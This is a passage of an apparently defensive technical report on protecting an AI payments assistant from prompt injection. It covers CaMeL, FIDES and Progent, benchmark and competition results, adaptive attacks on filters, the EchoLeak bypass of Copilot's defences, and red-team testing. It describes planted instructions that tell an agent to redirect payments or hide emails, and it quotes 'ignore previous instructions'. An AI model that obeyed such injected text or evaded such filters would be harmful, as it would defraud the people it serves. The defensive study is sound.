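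Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover what it calls lower-consequence outcomes, such as misinformation in an agent's response. The false £7,800 fee would be one such outcome, and it could cost the company £3,000 a month. Meta also expects difficulty with background processes, where asking for approval is disruptive or ineffective. The rule is based on expert judgement, and Meta illustrates it with hypothetical agents.

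### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) present six more detailed designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern gives up some generality.

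In the *action-selector* pattern, the model matches each request to an action from a fixed list and never sees the results. For example, a supplier who asks when an invoice will be paid gets the standard payment-status page.

In *plan-then-execute*, the model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. To handle an invoice, it might plan to read the email and the purchase order, then save a draft reply. A hidden instruction can't add a call, but it can change what the draft says. Even calls that look harmless can be risky if an attacker controls their inputs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only the "find" and "move" commands. An attacker could still use an injection to make it move sensitive files to a public drive.

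*Map-reduce* processes each document in a separate model run. Each run returns a tightly restricted answer, such as "yes" or "no" when asked whether an email contains an invoice, and other software combines the answers. One malicious email among 400 can then affect only the answer about that email.

The *dual-LLM* pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers in named variables, and the privileged model can refer to these variables by name without seeing their contents.

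In *code-then-execute*, the privileged model writes a complete program, which can include loops and branches, before any untrusted text arrives. *Context minimisation* guards against hostile users by deleting a user's request from the context once the model has turned it into, for example, a database query, so that the request can't influence how the model words the reply.

| Pattern | What it prevents | What an attacker can still do | Work it rules out |
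|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Tool results influencing the model | Word a request so that the model picks the wrong listed action | Requests that nobody anticipated |
| Plan-then-execute | Tool calls outside the plan | Change the values in planned calls | Tasks whose next step depends on the last result |
| Map-reduce | One document affecting how the agent handles another | Get their own document misclassified | Tasks that don't divide into separate documents |
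| Dual LLM | Untrusted text reaching the model that calls tools | Falsify the quarantined model's answers | Plans that depend on reading the content |
| Code-then-execute | Steps outside the program | Falsify values, including those that decide a branch | Tasks whose steps the model can't work out in advance |
| Context minimisation | A user's wording affecting later steps | Influence the step before the deletion | Conversations that rely on earlier wording |

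### One invoice through CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, introduced CaMeL in March 2025. It combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns with a record of where each value came from. CaMeL has three parts: a planning model, a quarantined model, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the plan and makes every tool call (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

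Suppose that Northgate's October invoice contains a hidden line telling any AI system to replace Northgate's bank account with the attacker's. Suppose also that the assistant still has the tool for editing supplier records, and that its payment tool accepts an account number. Priya asks the assistant to pay the invoice. The planning model receives her request and the tool descriptions, but not the email, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python:

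```
email   = read_email("Northgate", "October invoice")
amount  = ask_reader("What amount is due?", email, Number)
account = ask_reader("Which account is it payable to?", email, AccountNumber)
queue_payment("Northgate", amount, account)
```

The interpreter then runs the program:

1. It fetches the email and tags it with its source and with who may read it.
2. It passes the email to the quarantined model, which processes the hidden line along with everything else. This model has no tools, and the program has no step that edits a supplier record, so the record stays as it was.
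3. The quarantined model can still give a false answer. Suppose it returns £4,800 and the attacker's account number. The interpreter stores both values with tags showing that they came from the email, and the planning model never sees them.
4. Before queuing the payment, the interpreter runs the company's policy for that tool, a short function that examines the values and their tags. The policy accepts an account number only from a verified supplier record. This one came from an email, so the interpreter refuses the call.

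The tags and the policy stopped the payment. The dual-LLM pattern alone would have let it through, because the program made exactly the calls the planning model had written. If the program had taken the account number from Northgate's supplier record, the payment would have gone through to the right account. For a similar payment tool, Nikolaou and colleagues give a stricter rule that neither the recipient nor the amount may come from untrusted data. Under that rule, the program would also have to take the amount from the purchase order.

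*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that when a dual-LLM agent follows a fixed plan, untrusted text can affect a run only through the values the plan computes with. These values include the quarantined model's answers, so the company still needs a policy for each consequential tool.

CaMeL also requires documentation of the format of each tool's results, which ordinary agents can do without. An ordinary agent calls a tool and adapts to whatever comes back, whereas CaMeL's planning model must write code to handle the result before seeing it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, reports that the tool descriptions in two benchmarks lacked this information. The researchers had to add it to get reasonable task completion, though they consider this a modest, one-time job.

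Another limitation is that CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. A plan that omits a required approval may therefore not fail until the last step, after the company has paid for all the earlier model calls. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole program before it runs and sends any fault back to the planning model to fix.

### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, in which software labels data, combines the labels when data mix, and checks them before a sensitive action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible version developed at Microsoft.

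A FIDES label has two parts. The integrity part is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the confidentiality part is public (L) or secret (H). When two pieces of data combine, the result takes the more restrictive value of each part:

(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H)

The symbol ⊔ stands for this combination. For example, if an approved contract is trusted and secret, and an email is untrusted and public, a summary of both is untrusted and secret. One policy allows a consequential action only if the tool call and its inputs are trusted. Another allows data to be sent only if every recipient may read it. FIDES can also label data with a list of permitted readers. Text drawn from two documents may then go only to people on both lists.

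In a simple agent, the first email would make the whole context untrusted and block every later payment. FIDES instead puts the untrusted text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name, while trusted results stay visible to the model. The planning model in FIDES can choose each step after receiving the last trusted result, whereas CaMeL's writes the whole program in advance.

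Sometimes the planning model has to know something about the hidden text, such as whether it contains an invoice. FIDES can have a quarantined model answer yes or no and pass that answer to the planning model. The attacker then controls at most one bit of what the planning model sees, which is too little to carry an instruction. A choice among *n* options carries log₂ *n* bits, so an eight-digit account number carries only about 27 bits, but an attacker who controls that number could use it to steal money. A company should therefore also consider what a value controls, however short it is. Costa and colleagues did not include these restricted answers in their benchmark tests.

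### Limiting which calls the agent may make

Programmable privilege policies restrict tool calls instead of tracking data. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a checker between the agent and its tools. The checker compares each call with rules about tool names and inputs, and blocks any call that no rule allows. For Northgate's invoice, one rule might allow a single payment tool, with Northgate as the supplier and an amount of no more than £4,800.

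Writing rules for every task by hand would be slow, so Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. Because an attacker might influence those proposals, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, to compare each proposed policy with the current one. A change takes effect automatically if it allows no new tool calls; otherwise it needs approval.

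In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. Nobody can tell which tools the agent needs until it reads the email. The list includes summarizing recent Slack messages, so Progent requests approval for the extra tools. Another message then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model that drafts Progent's rules tries to permit this, the solver detects that the rule change would allow new tool calls, and the approver can refuse it.

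Information-flow control would reject the attacker's account number because it came from an email, whereas Progent would reject it because it doesn't match the rule. Progent can be added to an existing agent and doesn't require the company to label its data. But if the rule allows payment to any account, Progent can't reject the number based on its origin, because it doesn't track where the number came from. Information-flow control does track this, but someone must first decide which sources to trust.

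### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Testers plant instructions in the data the agent reads and measure how often the agent completes the user's task and how often the attacker succeeds.

In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, FIDES with policy checks stopped every attack. It completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four environments, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent and 42% for that agent with policy checks added. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to block. A better model reduced other failures. Completion of travel tasks rose from 41% to 68% with o1, a reasoning model.

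Shi and colleagues tested Progent with a simulated careless user who approved every policy expansion. Attack success fell to 1.0%, and task completion changed little. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions that would normally need approval. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded when Progent was rerun with handwritten policies.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe the success rate of attacks on CaMeL in the AgentDojo benchmark as near zero and CaMeL's task completion rate as high (*AgentDyn*). But Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its completion of banking tasks (*The LLMbda Calculus*). They built their own agent, Randori, on a system whose information-flow guarantees they proved by computer.

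| System on AgentDojo | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected agent | 84% on average | 152 | Costa and colleagues |
| FIDES with policy checks | 50% on average | 0 | Costa and colleagues |
| Progent, rules drafted by a model | Little changed | 1.0%, down from 39.9% | Shi and colleagues |
| Progent, rules written by hand | Under attack: 59.7% in banking, 88.5% in office tasks | 0% | *Bounded Agents* |
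| Randori, banking only | About the same as CaMeL without policy checks | 2 of 1,296 runs | Garby and colleagues |

The models and set-ups differ, so the table isn't a ranking. The choice of policy can matter as much as the choice of system. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the same software enforced two policies. The agent completed 33.2% of tasks under the FIDES policy and 62.5% under one that set rules for individual actions and inputs.

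These were fixed tests, and newer models often resist the standard attack without added defences. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two current models each resisted it in all 20 of their banking trials. The only effect of adding a strict list of approved payees was to reduce task completion from 100% to 80%, because the list blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. An accounts department might well want a person to check that payment anyway.

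In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences and found that those controlling an agent's actions could triple its computing cost. A company that processes 400 documents a day may accept this increase more readily than one running a live chat service.

### When the plan has to change

Li and colleagues argue that AgentDojo makes systems that plan in advance look better than they are, because by their count only 6 of its 97 tasks require replanning. All 60 tasks in their benchmark, AgentDyn, require it. The tasks cover shopping, software management and daily life, and take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Each also includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first, so an agent that ignores all outside instructions can't finish.

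The tests below used AgentDojo's standard attack. Tool Filter has a model choose the necessary tools at the start and removes the rest. DRIFT also plans in advance, but a second component can approve departures from the plan.

| Defence on AgentDyn | Completed, GPT-4o | Attack success, GPT-4o | Completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
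| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any model. Its perfect security score therefore means little, because an agent that does nothing would score the same. Li and colleagues attribute these failures to CaMeL's fixed program. Progent lost so much utility because its rules were inaccurate when there were many tools, and over a long task it ended up blocking nearly all the useful tools.

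The test may be somewhat harsh on these systems. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, whereas a company could have a clerk approve a revised plan. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tasks, so missing policies may partly explain the score of zero. The models tested were also fairly old by 2026, though Li and colleagues report that the defences struggled with newer ones too.

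How much this matters depends on the work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email assistant's choice of actions should depend on untrusted text. But Costa and colleagues classed 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks as ones where the right steps or answer depend on the data. A company can measure this in its own work by counting how many of 200 past invoices needed a step that nobody could have listed beforehand.

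None of these results come from production use. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK, two toolkits for building agents, but tested the integrations on a version of AgentDojo. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' case studies compare possible designs. The results don't show how many real frauds these systems would stop in an accounts department or how many genuine payments they would delay.

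### False data, wrong policies and untrusted plans

Labels record where data came from but don't show whether the data is true. If staff approve the forged Amendment 3, CaMeL and FIDES will treat its fee as trusted contract data, and every step of the plan will run as intended. Costa and colleagues also exclude attacks that only alter text, such as a planted line that makes a summary come out empty, and Progent doesn't address these either. The main protection against false data is still to control what enters the contract store and to phone the supplier.

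A guarantee also covers only what the policy specifies. If the company forgets to write a rule about account numbers, the interpreter will send money to the attacker.

Even a correct policy can fail if the software loses track of a label, as Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL. Suppose a program sets a variable to "low fee" and changes it only if Northgate's confidential fee exceeds £5,000. If the fee doesn't exceed that amount, the change never runs, so CaMeL leaves the variable labelled public even though it now reveals that the fee is £5,000 or less. Refusals can also leak data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that an attacker who sees a refused call with its inputs may learn secrets from them, while seeing only the tool's name is harmless. Error messages that suppliers can see should therefore leave out the inputs.

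The hardest tasks are those where the untrusted text determines the steps. A program can include branches for different cases, but an attacker may then be able to choose which branch runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and describes it in agents that operate a computer through its screen. In the payments example, a program that pays urgent invoices the same day and others after 30 days would let any supplier get paid early by writing "urgent" on an invoice.

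For routine invoices, the company can use programs written by developers instead of having a model write the plan. A quarantined model sorts each email into one of five categories: invoice, credit note, question, request to change bank details, or other. Developers write and test one program for each category. An attacker can still get an email into the wrong category, so every program has to be safe for any email it might receive. The programs for bank details and "other" only add the request to a clerk's queue. Unusual cases then take longer, because a person has to decide what to do with them.

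## Filters and model training against injected instructions

Even if a clerk handles every unusual case, a model still reads each supplier's email, and an instruction hidden in one can make it report a false amount or choose the wrong category. The main ways to reduce this risk are to mark outside text, run classifiers that look for attacks, and train the model not to follow instructions in that text. None of these methods guarantees that the model will ignore an injected instruction, and their measured success depends heavily on who wrote the test attacks.

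### How marking, classifiers and training work

The simplest form of marking puts a delimiter, a recognisable string of characters, before and after Northgate's email. A standing instruction tells the model to treat everything between them as data. An attacker who knows the closing delimiter can include it in the email, so that the next line seems to come from the company. The harness can prevent this by using a new random delimiter each time. Spotlighting, a set of techniques from Microsoft researchers, includes denser marking, such as replacing every space in the email with an unusual character. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the email. These methods add almost no overhead, but they rely on the model following one piece of text in its context over another.

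A classifier is a separate, usually small model that scores text for signs of an attack. The text can be an incoming email, a draft reply or a proposed tool call. The harness blocks or holds anything that scores above a threshold. Developers commonly build classifiers by training a small language model on a mix of harmless text and known attacks.

Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, use embeddings instead. They keep a set *R* of vectors from harmless passages and a set *A* from known attacks, and score each retrieved passage *p* as

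score(*p*) = α · *d*(*p*, *R*) − β · *d*(*p*, *A*)

Here *d* is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) to the nearest vector in the set, and α and β are weights. Suppose both weights are 1. A hidden command to change a bank account might be 0.6 from the nearest harmless passage and 0.1 from the nearest known attack, for a score of 0.5. If the attacker reworded it as a routine notice about remittance details, the distances might be 0.2 and 0.5, and the score would drop to −0.3.

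Some detectors examine the agent's behaviour instead of the wording of the text. MELON records the agent's tool calls, then runs the model again on the same tool results, but replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise those results. If the model tries to change Northgate's bank account in both runs, the instruction probably came from the email, not from Priya.

Training changes the model itself. Developers rank the sources of text, typically with their own instructions first, the user's next, and retrieved documents and tool results last. They then train the model on examples in which a document contains a planted instruction. In one common method, each example pairs a good response, which carries on with the user's task, with a bad response, which obeys the document. Training increases

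log P(good response | context) − log P(bad response | context)

This makes the bad response less likely in contexts similar to the examples. An attack unlike any of the examples may still work.

### A layered defence against a fixed list of attacks

Ramakrishnan and Balaji combined a content filter, marked prompts and a check on the model's responses. The three layers together cut the attack success rate from 73.2% to 8.7% and kept 94.3% of normal task performance. The introduction to their paper describes this as 89.4% of attacks mitigated, but the results section gives 88.1%, which is what the two rates imply:

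(73.2 − 8.7) / 73.2 ≈ 88.1%

About 27% of the attacks failed with no defence, and the percentage measures the improvement from that baseline, so neither number is the share of attacks that the layers caught.

The attack set contained 847 cases, made up of 200 templates and 647 variations on them. Some gave direct commands, while others reframed the model's role or were designed to extract data or influence later rounds of retrieval. The most basic cases used familiar phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and the filter's keyword matching looked for words such as "ignore". The filter alone cut the success of these basic attacks by 78%, but that of the most sophisticated ones by only 42%. Nobody reworked an attack after seeing it fail, which Ramakrishnan and Balaji acknowledge as a limitation.

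The seven models included GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, all from 2023, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. The 94.3% comes from general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and from question answering, and might not hold for an agent that uses tools. The full defence also wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless passages. At that rate, the payments assistant would wrongly flag about 23 of its 400 documents a day.

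### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks tuned to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten of the defences target prompt injection, and the other two target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

Their automated attacks all ran in a loop that proposed malicious texts, measured how close each came to working, and used the best ones to produce the next batch. In the search version, a language model rewrote the best candidates. In the reinforcement-learning version, the team trained the attacking model on its successes. A third version used the target model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input affect the output. The team also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to beat the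 defences by hand.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Search | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Reinforcement learning | 100% of cases tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text | Search | Above 90% each |
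| PIGuard | Classifies text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Compares two runs | Search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The same defences had performed very well in tests with fixed attacks. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompt-based defences, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on that benchmark.

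Many of the texts that got past the classifiers contained nothing obviously malicious. They presented the harmful step as office procedure, such as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's task. A classifier strict enough to flag such text would also flag much genuine business correspondence, including suppliers' notices about new remittance procedures.

These tests favoured the attackers. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed ample computing power, and their search attack received the classifier's confidence score after every attempt. A criminal who emails the payments assistant would normally not see that score, but several of these detectors are free to download, so the criminal could practise on a private copy first. The search attack also beat MELON 76% of the time, even when it used no knowledge of that defence.

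On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. A company that runs an automated attack tool and finds no weakness therefore can't conclude that a skilled person would also fail.

### A public competition with 13 models

The security company Gray Swan runs a public competition, supported by AI developers and government institutes, in which people attack models with planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In late 2025, 464 people made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

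In a simulated task, each contestant controlled one piece of text, such as an email, a code comment or part of a web page. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted message is meant to make the assistant mark an email about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final response gave the user no hint of it. Ordinary software checked the action, and a language model judged the response.

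Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, including a version of SecAlign, which Meta had trained specifically to resist injection. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. General ability was a poor predictor of robustness, as the correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its attack success rate was weak (*r* = −0.31) and could have arisen by chance.

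Although few attempts succeeded, contestants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept accumulating at a fairly steady pace, so contestants had not run out of working attacks. Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks against the other models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, whereas none that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with minor changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A criminal who finds an attack on a strong model may therefore be able to reuse it widely.

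Unlike most criminals, the contestants could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The contestants also put more effort into attacking some models than others. Most models ran without extended reasoning, and none of the agents had the extra filters that some products add.

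### How robust were models in late 2026?

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held further rounds of the competition up to August 2026 and has added a bounty for attacks on complete commercial agents. It also turns successful attacks into a benchmark that AI developers cite in system cards, the documents that report tests of a new model.

In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 0.1% after one attempt per scenario and 1.0% after 15. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate after 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic chose how to present the results. Anthropic omits models that contestants had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than the rest.

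Skilled people wrote this benchmark's 1,804 attacks, but the test is fixed. Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which trains on the same scenarios it later attacks. The table gives results for two models with extended reasoning on. The extra safeguards are mainly probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them. For browser use, they also include a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls.

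| Test | Kind of evidence | Fable 5.1 alone | Fable 5.1 with safeguards | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, at least one success in 15 attempts | Fixed test | 1.0% | Not reported | 4.8% | Not reported |
| Browser use, share of attempts | Fixed test | 2.64% | 0% | 2.09% | 0% |
| Computer use, share of attempts | Adaptive test | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
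| Coding, earlier attacker, share of attempts | Adaptive test | 9.26% | 2.05% | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, share of attempts | Adaptive test | 56.87% | 12.80% | 90.93% | 18.21% |

The results for Opus 5 depended heavily on the attacker. Attacks on its browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, which led The Decoder to report that the model might have solved browser-based prompt injection. In September, the stronger coding attacker succeeded in 91% of attempts against the same model, and in 18% with probes running. The results don't conflict, because the tests cover different kinds of work, but a buyer who had seen only the browser result would have had far too much confidence in the model.

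Anthropic considers the stronger attacker's test conditions highly permissive, because it makes 200 attempts per scenario and has practised on the same scenarios. That is fair, but the probes may also have had an advantage. Gray Swan trained the earlier version of the attacker against older Claude models and then ran it unchanged. If it trained the stronger version the same way, that version never learned to evade the probes.

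Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed, even against good models. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model controlled a computer through its screen. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, success within 200 would have been almost certain. Attacks evidently kept failing in some scenarios and succeeded early in others, so an average rate is a poor guide to the risk in any one workflow.

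Developers are hard to compare because they publish different information. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. Anthropic's figures are more detailed but go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test.

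### Do layers multiply?

Vendors and security teams often argue that several imperfect filters add up to a very good one. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Independence is a strong assumption, however. It means that an attack which has already beaten two filters is no more likely than any other to beat the third.

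Suppose instead that 5% of attacks evade all three filters, perhaps because they read like ordinary office procedure. Each filter still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. The share that gets past all three is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.050

That is 5%, or fifty times the first estimate. A fourth or fifth filter with the same blind spot would barely change it.

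Anthropic's results for real safeguards suggest that the benefit of adding probes depends on the model. With the stronger coding attacker, probes cut the attack success rate on Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, leaving about a fifth of the successful attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted the attacker much better without probes, with an attack success rate of 19.47%. If probes had blocked the same share of attacks on Sonnet 5, the rate would have fallen to about 3.9%, but it fell only to 15.76%. A likely explanation is that Sonnet 5 already resisted most of the attacks that the probes can recognise, though the probes may work less well with that model.

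One safeguard can also weaken another. When Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as too risky, an older model, Opus 4.8, handles it instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every attack that succeeded without probes in place came through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. The two models' results aren't directly comparable, because the rerouted requests may have contained the more dangerous attacks. Anthropic nevertheless attributes almost all of the difference between Fable 5.1 and its predecessor to this rerouting.

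Even independent filters give less protection against an attacker who can test them separately. If each of three filters takes about ten attempts to beat, an attacker who can keep what worked on one while moving on to the next needs about 30 attempts in total, compared with about 1,000 for one who has to beat all three at once by chance. A company should therefore avoid revealing which filter blocked a message.

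### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In 2025 the security company Aim Security got past several layers of defense in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. In the attack, called EchoLeak, an outsider could send an employee an email and wait for Copilot to retrieve it while answering a later question. Copilot's answer could then carry internal data to a server the outsider controlled.

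Copilot had at least three protections along that path. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but it didn't recognise the email as an attack. A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it didn't cover every way of writing a link. A browser rule limited the sites from which a page could load content, but the permitted sites included a Microsoft service that could pass a request on to another server.

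The three protections were of different kinds and failed for different reasons, so the researchers could defeat them one by one without finding a blind spot that all three shared. The browser rule was also a deterministic control, and it worked as configured, but its list of allowed destinations was too broad. A narrower list might have stopped the leak even after the classifier and the link filter had failed.

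Microsoft catalogued the EchoLeak flaw as CVE-2025-32711, rated it critical and fixed it on its own servers. It reported no affected customers. EchoLeak is good evidence that a layered commercial product can fail, but not that attackers used the flaw to steal data.

### What filters are still good for

Every added filter also brings false alarms. If three filters each wrongly flag 1% of harmless documents, and their mistakes are independent, together they flag

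1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

or about 12 of the assistant's 400 documents a day. If all three flagged the same documents, the number would fall to 4, but filters that similar would probably miss the same attacks as well. Twelve a day is about 3,000 a year. The rates found on web pages and in résumés imply only about 1 to 70 documents with planted instructions in that time. Nearly all the alerts would therefore be false, and a clerk who sees 40 false alarms for each real attack may well stop reading them carefully.

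ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend using filters against prompt injection, but David C of the NCSC, one of those agencies, has warned about the weakness of blocklists and about products claimed to stop injection. Both pieces of advice are expert judgement, and a company can follow both by using filters without relying on them to block any consequential action. The adaptive tests support David C's warning, but Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks.

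Crude attacks are probably common, although much of the evidence from web pages comes from searches for well-known phrases. A filter that blocks them lets fewer hostile texts reach the model and gives staff early warning of attempted attacks. If the filter misses one in ten attacks, an attacker who sends ten different messages will set off about nine alerts, unless they have practised on a copy of the filter.

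Marking adds so little overhead that the payments assistant can use it on every email. One classifier on incoming documents is probably worthwhile too, provided that it sends flagged invoices to a clerk instead of deleting them, since a deleted invoice would leave a supplier unpaid. The choice of model may matter more than a second or third filter. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against one model and more than 24% of the time against most of its competitors. Neither the filters nor the choice of model replaces the limits outside the model that the company set for each attack path before deployment.

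## Testing before release and widening access in stages

The payments assistant now has limits in the payments system, a fixed program for each type of email and a classifier on incoming documents. Published attack success rates can't show whether these controls work together, because the rates come from tests of other agents with other tools. The company has to attack a copy of its assistant, then release the real one in stages in case the testers missed something.

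### Attacking the whole system

Testers derive the attack goals from the threat model. They turn each path from untrusted text to a consequential action into a goal, and ordinary software can check whether an attack has achieved it. One goal might be to queue a payment to an account that staff have not verified, and another to put one supplier's prices in a draft to a different supplier. Dehghantanha suggests a fixed budget for every attack route, such as 100 trials each, because testers may otherwise spend most of their time on the easiest route.

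The copy needs the same model, prompts, tools and rules as the real assistant, but a test mailbox and a payments system that moves no real money. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) tested a research assistant built by NVIDIA this way in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*. They tested the whole workflow because some failures arise only when models, tools and data interact. They ran attacks with and without defences to measure the defences' effect, and released records of 10,796 complete runs, including the intermediate tool calls.

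Testers should deliver each attack by the route a real attacker would use. For example, they could email an invoice with white-on-white text to the test mailbox, or upload the forged Amendment 3 from a junior account. Pasting the text into the model's context would skip the filters, the approval step and the search, any of which might stop the attack. Testers should know how the defences work, see the result of each attempt and rewrite the attacks that failed.

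Software then records how far each attempt got. OpenAI distinguishes an attempted action from a completed impact. In its example, a coding agent reads a planted instruction to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. If the code repository's rules block both changes, the agent may waste time or propose something harmful, but nothing reaches production.

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts to get an unverified account paid. The planted text reaches the model in 240 of them, the model outputs the forbidden call in 30, and the payments system refuses all 30. No attack succeeds, but the model is fairly easy to fool, and a single rule in the payments system prevents every loss.

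Only 30 of the 300 attempts tested that rule. Repeating the same call would add little, because a deterministic control returns the same result each time. Engineers should instead send varied forbidden calls directly to the payments system, as though an attacker had complete control of the model. They could add spaces to an account number, split a payment in two, change the currency or cite an order the company has already paid.

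The assistant should never judge its own test results. Dehghantanha recommends judging them from independent records, such as file changes and outbound network traffic, and having people check 10% to 20% of the automatic judgements. Testers should also reset the system between trials so that a note saved in one doesn't affect the next.

The same version of the assistant also has to do its normal work, for example by processing 200 past invoices for which clerks know the right outcome. In the *AutoDojo* tests, two filters cut the completion of ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model.

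### What a clean result means

Suppose that each of the 300 attempts had the same chance *p* of success, that the attempts were independent and that all of them failed. The chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The true success rate could therefore still be about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of attempts, gives nearly the same answer. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents connected to business software, uses this rule where no attempts succeeded.

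At that rate, 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. To lower the upper bound on that chance to 5%, testers would need about 5,800 attempts without a success, each a full run of the agent. Few companies will do that for every attack goal, which is a good reason to put the firmest limits outside the model.

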